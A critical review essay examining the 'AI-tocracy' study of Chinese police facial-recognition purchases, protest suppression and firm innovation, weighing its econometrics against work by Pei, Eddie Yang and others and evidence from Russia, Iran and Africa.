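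Protests delayed by weather are less of a worry. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) points out that people who skip a film on a sunny weekend may see it later, and protesters could likewise wait for a storm to pass. Beraja and colleagues add up unrest by quarter, so a protest delayed by a week is usually still counted in the same quarter.

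The published weather-based estimate of 0.377 is also on the high side, since it comes from a single random split of the data and the median over 100 splits was 0.241. The finding still holds at the median, but 0.241 is close to the simple estimate of 0.2, so little remains of the gap that the authors try to explain.

An instrument that uses only rain, thunder and wind speed also gives a significant estimate between 0.2 and 0.4, so the result does not depend on using LASSO to choose among many variables. The claim that police buy more facial recognition after unrest would be believable even without the weather data, given the timing of the purchases and the cameras that came with them.

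### Whether AI caused the weaker response to weather

Beraja and colleagues find that protest-friendly weather raises unrest less where the police own more AI. Even if the weather is random, this does not show that AI suppresses unrest, because the police chose where to buy it. They bought more where they had more unrest, and those places may differ in other ways that explain the weaker response to weather.

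The study's own estimates show that AI was far from randomly assigned. In the estimates that count AI and cameras jointly, one standard deviation more of both is associated with about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest in a three-month period with average weather. It is associated with less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.43 standard deviations more favorable to protest than average. This is probably because police buy the equipment where they expect unrest.

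The best evidence in "AI-tocracy" that police AI itself makes the difference is that AI bought by other public bodies shows no clear effect. The coefficient is −0.044 (standard error 0.030) for other public bodies' AI and −0.227 (standard error 0.115) for police AI. But these two coefficients may not differ significantly from each other, even though the one for police AI is closer to statistical significance.

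The article does not test the difference, but its published figures allow a rough calculation. The gap between the coefficients is about 0.18. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.115² + 0.030²), or about 0.12. That puts the gap at about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in eight. The versions that control for population give gaps of 1.6 and 1.7 standard errors. The estimates are not independent, since they come from the same prefectures and the same weather, and a positive correlation between them would make the gap more convincing. Putting both kinds of AI into one regression would test the difference directly.

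It is also somewhat unclear which contracts belong on each side of this comparison. The article's text reports 28,023 public security contracts and 6,557 others, but multiplying the averages in its summary table by the 8,167 observations gives about 13,800 and 18,700, respectively. The combined totals are fairly close, so the table may use a narrower definition of public security, but the article does not say so. The same table implies about 19,800 unrest events, roughly twice the 9,267 reported in the text. These discrepancies may be errors in description that don't affect the regressions, and anyone with the replication files should be able to check.

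Another possibility is that the weather index predicts unrest better in some places than in others. "AI-tocracy" builds the index from the weather that predicts unrest across China. It reports that this link comes mainly from places with little police AI, and attributes this to AI weakening the link elsewhere. But if thunder keeps people at home in the south while cold does so in the north, an index that relies heavily on thunder will predict unrest badly in northern cities, regardless of how much AI their police have.

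A more convincing test would use police AI that arrived for reasons unrelated to local conditions, for instance through a national program that reached some prefectures years before others. Without such a test, the abstract's claim of suppression is too strong, because the evidence could also reflect tighter censorship or other differences between places that bought a lot of AI and those that did not.

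### Whether police contracts caused the new software

The result for firms is better supported in one respect, because the software counts come from a government register rather than the news. Firms do release more software after they win a police contract. It is less clear that police contracts have a larger effect than other public contracts. In places with unrest, the difference between the two falls from 9.8 products to a statistically insignificant 4.0 once Beraja and colleagues control for firm size and contract value. For commercial software alone, the difference falls from 5.5 products to 2.0 and also loses its significance.

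The authors object that this control is too strict. They are right about the value of the contract but not about the size of the firm, because they measure size before the contract and the contract therefore cannot have caused it. The article combines the two in a single index, so a reader cannot tell which one matters. Controlling for a firm's age and its earlier software output barely changes the results, which suggests that contract value may account for most of the index's effect on them.

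The control also raises the estimated two-year gain for firms with non-police contracts from 0.8 products to 4.6. The total gain for police contractors changes much less, from 10.6 to 8.6. With the control, contracts from hospitals and schools look about half as valuable as police contracts. If that is right, ordinary public spending accounts for more of the growth than the article's main comparison suggests, and access to police data accounts for less.

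With the same control, the weather-based estimate of the difference is 4.1 products, almost the same as the 4.0 but more precise. Using weather helps with the concern that unrest may occur when the industry is doing well for other reasons, but weather does not determine which firm wins the contract. If the police pick firms that are about to expand, the weather-based estimate will have the same bias. The authors found no sign that the winners were already pulling ahead of other firms before they won contracts, which makes such selection less likely but cannot exclude it.

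Software counts are also a poor measure of quality. A firm that registers one product in ten parts has the same count as a firm with ten useful products. The authors point out that firms with more software have higher market values, but large firms would tend to have both.

The customer labels were only 72% accurate, but the reported errors would make the commercial gains look smaller than they were. The authors report that the program was very accurate for government software and cautious about calling anything commercial, and that it put too many products in the "general" category instead. The labels would be a bigger problem if the program had often labeled police software as commercial, because the commercial gains could then be an illusion.

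The estimate behind the claim that other firms did not lose out is surprisingly large. Among firms that never won a contract, those with headquarters in places that had unrest released about 24 more products in the following two years, with a standard error of 10. That is more than twice the gain for firms that won police contracts. "AI-tocracy" treats the extra commercial software as suggestive evidence of positive spillovers, but it is hard to see how firms could gain more from a neighbor's contract than from their own. It seems more likely that unrest is common in places where the software industry is growing quickly anyway. The authors answer this concern for contract winners by noting that the police generally buy from firms based elsewhere, but that answer does not apply to firms in the same city as the unrest.

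## Whether AI explains autocratic control in China and elsewhere

Facial recognition could reduce protest in Chinese cities and still be a small part of what keeps the Communist Party in power. The political scientist Minxin Pei takes roughly this view in *The Sentinel State* (2024), which draws on yearbooks in which Chinese local governments report their accomplishments and sometimes disclose how many people the authorities watch and who does the watching. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, Pei says that technology has greatly enhanced the party's surveillance, but that it relies mainly on labor and organization.

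Pei estimates that the most common kind of informant, the *xinxiyuan*, makes up 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, or between 9.8 and 15.4 million people. This excludes informants recruited by the police, and China has only about 2 million uniformed police. Most informants are unpaid. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the National People's Congress, a local government may assign five people to watch one person. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of what the *xinxiyuan* report concerns dissidents and other supposed enemies. The rest is general information for officials about what is going on in society. Neighbors may hear about a planned gathering a week before a camera could record it.

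Pei does not mention the AI-tocracy paper in either interview, and his claim is compatible with the paper's. Beraja and colleagues estimate the effect of additional police AI in places that already have party cells and informants, and AI can add something to a system that depends mainly on people.

Pei's account suggests another explanation for the result in "AI-tocracy". A nervous local government might recruit informants at the same time as it buys facial recognition, and the informants' effect would then appear in the regression as an effect of the software. The paper's check on police hiring would not detect this, because most informants are not on the police payroll.

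The two accounts also seem to disagree about labor. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers after buying AI, while Pei says that high-tech surveillance doesn't save money because the cameras need constant cleaning and the software needs constant updates. Both could be right if software replaces some patrols while neighbors continue to inform on each other.

Pei also complains that nearly all coverage of China's high-tech surveillance relies on procurement records, which show what the state bought but not how the system works. The criticism applies to the economists too, since they use contract data, although they at least try to measure what happened after the purchases.

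### Whether repression spoils the data

The AI-tocracy argument depends on surveillance states having plenty of data. Eddie Yang, a political scientist (not the David Yang who co-wrote the AI-tocracy paper), argues that repression makes some of those data worse. A censorship program learns from people's posts how to recognize dissent. People who fear punishment keep quiet or write in code, so the program gets few examples of what it is supposed to catch. Greater repression therefore makes the program less accurate. In a crisis, people may suddenly write what they think, in words that were rare in the program's training data.

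Yang tested this with 10 million Chinese social media posts and a censorship model from a Chinese company, an experiment the writer Cory Doctorow describes in Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*. The posts came from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. Yang used the model to identify the posts it would now block, then simulated what would happen if the people who wrote them had censored or falsified their views. The AI performed worse the more they did so.

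Yang reports a larger drop in accuracy during crises in the paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). More data of the same kind hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users helped significantly. According to Doctorow, the model was still far less accurate than one trained on uncensored posts. Yang kept the main findings in a 2025 conference version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

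The experiment is a simulation, so its results depend on how closely the simulated self-censorship resembles real self-censorship. Doctorow treats the early pandemic posts as uncensored public opinion, but the people who wrote them had lived with censorship for decades and were probably already careful.

The political scientist Henry Farrell brought Yang's paper to a wider audience in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). He used it to argue against the historian Yuval Harari, who had argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information from a handicap for dictatorships into an advantage. Farrell and two co-authors had already objected that dictators would train their systems on bad data, and Farrell welcomed Yang's experiment as the evidence their essay had lacked. Farrell does not discuss the AI-tocracy paper, and Yang's abstract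 refers only to "an emerging literature" on AI and autocratic control.

Yang's argument applies much less to facial recognition than to censorship, because people can avoid writing a post more easily than they can hide their faces from cameras. A state that films more of its citizens collects more images of faces, the kind of data that helped the firms in the AI-tocracy study. The argument matters more when the police want to use software to decide whom to look for. Beraja and colleagues mention that an autocrat could use AI to identify people who are likely to join unrest, but their contract data do not show how often the police used it that way.

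Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, make a similar distinction between confirming the identity of a known suspect and finding unknown threats in a whole population. In their example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99% accurate for both threats and innocent people, it will probably catch at least nine of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then ignore most of the alerts or harass thousands of innocent citizens.

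The claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic goes too far. If better software flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms instead of 10,000. Face matching might come close to that rate with good photographs. Predicting who will protest is much harder, because people change their behavior once they learn what the software looks for.

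Inaccurate surveillance may also deter people who believe it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. This deterrence would appear in the economists' data as a real reduction in protest, but it might not last, since people who see the system fail may lose their fear of it.

Autocracies can also get better data from abroad. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and Roberts argue that data from democracies are valuable for repressive AI, while censorship and propaganda affect AI that democracies build. The Journal of Democracy, which published the essay, wrote in its summary that autocracies "have the advantage". In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Eddie Yang notes that Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million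 in Chinese-language Wikipedia.

This advantage has limits. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law points out that political discussion in China often uses slang and coded phrases that are uncommon on Western platforms. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that censors cannot collect examples of this coded language. Chinese platforms still employ human censors to judge ambiguous cases.

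### Evidence from other countries

Beraja and colleagues name Russia as the next country where AI and autocracy may strengthen each other. It uses facial recognition for political control and has a strong domestic industry. Their evidence for the industry's strength is an American government ranking of facial-recognition algorithms, in which Chinese firms held the top four places and Chinese and Russian firms together held five of the top ten. Russia therefore had only one place in the top ten, and a high rank does not show that the firm earned it because of police contracts.

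The evidence that Russia uses facial recognition against protesters is much better. *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, draws on court rulings, case files and testimony from detainees in Moscow and elsewhere to show that the authorities hide their use of the technology. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*, Moscow police reportedly arrest people on their way to demonstrations. This is the sort of prevention that the AI-tocracy paper discusses, but neither source estimates how many protests it stops.

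AI explains autocratic control less well in Iran. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how, after the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to find women who broke the dress code. Women continued to defy the code, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The cameras may have deterred some smaller protests, but the government survived the January protests by shooting at protesters, possibly killing more than 30,000.

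The effect of imported systems probably depends on the buyer's political institutions. Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* studies technology transfers from Huawei around the world and finds that their effect on digital surveillance and repression varies with the institutions a country already had. It uses generalized synthetic controls, which use data from countries that did not receive transfers to estimate what would have happened without them in countries that did. This tests the effect of imported technology more directly than the export study's correlation with declining elections, though Huawei sells a lot besides facial recognition.

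*Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a research summary from Stanford's democracy center, also reports that autocracies are no more likely than other countries to receive Huawei transfers. These transfers are a different category from China's surveillance AI deals, so the result is compatible with the finding that those deals lean toward autocracies, but it is a reason not to extend that finding to all Chinese technology. Confidentiality clauses in many Huawei contracts make both patterns harder to establish.

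Researchers disagree about which governments gain most from AI surveillance. Pei expects governments that import the technology to gain some capacity but never to match China, because "they cannot import the CCP" and its informants. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, think AI may matter most in countries without such a network, since their governments can now buy part of what China took decades to build. These governments have the most to gain if cameras mostly replace informants, but they will gain little if cameras work well only when somebody local can follow up on what they record. The fall in police hiring in the AI-tocracy paper is some evidence that cameras replace people, but it comes from places where the party already had its network of informants.

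A few examples of the first possibility come from Africa. According to the South China Morning Post, researchers at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain found that African governments often used "smart city" systems against opponents and peaceful dissidents. One of the researchers, Tony Roberts, said that unregulated surveillance has a chilling effect on protest. That is plausible, but it is not an estimate of how much protest these systems prevent.

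### The 2022 protests and after

The unrest data in the AI-tocracy paper end in 2020, so they don't cover the protests of 2022. That October, banners on a Beijing bridge called for freedom, elections and Xi Jinping's removal. In November, after a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper against the lockdowns, which many of them blamed for the deaths. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes the demonstrations as probably the largest against the government since 1989. The biggest were in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometers from the fire.

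These protests are strong evidence that surveillance had not made mass protest impossible in China. They are weaker evidence against the economists' estimate, which is consistent with substantial protest even where the police have far more AI than average. The estimate is also about differences between prefectures, while the lockdowns angered people across the country at once. A more relevant test would be whether protests were smaller in cities with more police AI than in other cities under similar lockdowns.

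Pei attributes the slow response mostly to timing and bureaucracy rather than technology. The protests broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and the Shanghai authorities waited for instructions from Beijing. Pei thinks that failing to crack down within 24 hours encourages imitation. If he is right about the delay, the cameras may have worked while nobody with authority was ready to act on what they recorded.

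Something similar happened in 2024, when tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometers at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat dumplings. The authorities monitored the rides for weeks but, according to Weber, were still shocked by their popularity. They shut the rides down only after bicycles had clogged the highway.

Digital control had worked more effectively in the same province in 2022, when depositors tried to travel to protest against banks that had frozen their money. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' pandemic health codes red, which barred them from traveling. The officials knew whom they wanted to stop, so they didn't need prediction or facial recognition. However, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such abuses added to the anger behind the later protests.

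Carrozza and colleagues add that dissent recorded by the China Dissent Monitor has continued to rise. But the monitor's records start when the police already had a great deal of AI, so they don't cover earlier protests. A weaker economy could also have increased protest despite better surveillance. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent.

### Language models and combined police data

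Facial recognition is now only one of the tools Chinese police can use. Weber says that language models, especially DeepSeek's, can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, and can suggest where to send patrols. Cities and provinces have also begun to combine their data. Two regional systems, around Beijing and Shanghai, together cover about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population. A name or face is much more useful to police when they can connect it to the person's travel and phone records.

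Weber answers Pei by arguing that machines will take over more of the work that now requires people. Drones can already follow protesters, and Weber expects robots eventually to make arrests. For now, robots are allowed only to identify suspicious behavior, and police guidance calls them "digital assistants, not digital deciders". In March 2025, the computer company Lenovo introduced a system for Yichang and Wuyishan in which a central AI agent directs other agents that carry out decisions. Weber imagines such a system confining protesters to their neighborhoods and assigning them community service. The evidence for the Lenovo system comes from the state-run *China Daily* and a page on Baidu, which are more reliable on what the developers promised than on how well the system works.

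Weber and Anastasopoulos and Lian do not cite Beraja's papers, but the newer systems make it more plausible that AI helps the police, because they address a weakness of the older ones, which needed people to watch the screens and connect the records. They less clearly support the other half of the AI-tocracy loop, in which police contracts help firms develop commercial products. In Weber's account of DeepSeek, the police benefit from a general-purpose model, and nothing suggests that police data made it good. A firm may learn something useful from adapting such a model for the police, but that benefit would be different from access to millions of faces, and probably smaller.

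Yang's data problem also applies to language models that judge public opinion or look for dissent in citizens' messages, because they need citizens to be honest. It does not apply to models that help officers search video. The facial-recognition results therefore provide little evidence about whether censorship would help or harm a Chinese language-model industry.

### What is specific to autocracy

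Beraja and colleagues compare AI in China with aerospace in the Soviet Union and chemistry in imperial Germany. They say that each regime seemed to gain power from the technology and supported its development, but they do not test this.

The Soviet case fits only if "power" includes military strength and prestige. Rockets could threaten the United States but were of little use against demonstrations. The Soviet Union also had no real commercial market for space engineers to serve, so it mostly lacked the spillover that matters most in the Chinese study. Imperial Germany had such a market, but its chemical firms sold dyes and drugs to private customers around the world, and it is unclear how much they owed to the Kaiser's wish for control. Both regimes also eventually fell. The comparisons show that autocracies can innovate, but they are poor evidence that innovation keeps autocracies in power.

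A more basic problem is that government demand may produce new industries in democracies too, including the French nuclear programs that the authors mention alongside military research. If so, the growth of Chinese firms after police contracts does not show that autocracy is good for AI, since any supplier might benefit from a large customer with useful data.

The authors reply that the effect may matter more in autocracies, which are otherwise bad places to innovate. They also suggest that a ruler who needs AI for control has a reason not to seize the firms that make it. This protection would be a benefit specific to autocracy, but they do not test for it, and they warn in the same article that even China's most successful entrepreneurs are at the mercy of the party.

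The results of *AI-tocracy* also suggest that political motives add little to a contract's value, since firms gained about as much from police contracts in places with less unrest. Autocracy could still matter by increasing the number of contracts and removing limits on the use of data. However, *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that censorship and surveillance can hinder research in general even while they supply data to AI, and *AI-tocracy* measures only the second effect.

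In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as centralized data and gaps in regulation, in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary greatly between types of government. They compared six systems, including American license-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese police platform. They chose the six partly because public documentation was available, so the comparison cannot show how common these features are.

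The claim about control is the part of the thesis that is specific to autocracies. A democratic government can also use cameras to intimidate protesters, but it has to hand them to its opponents if it loses the next election, while an autocrat can use them to avoid ever facing that risk.
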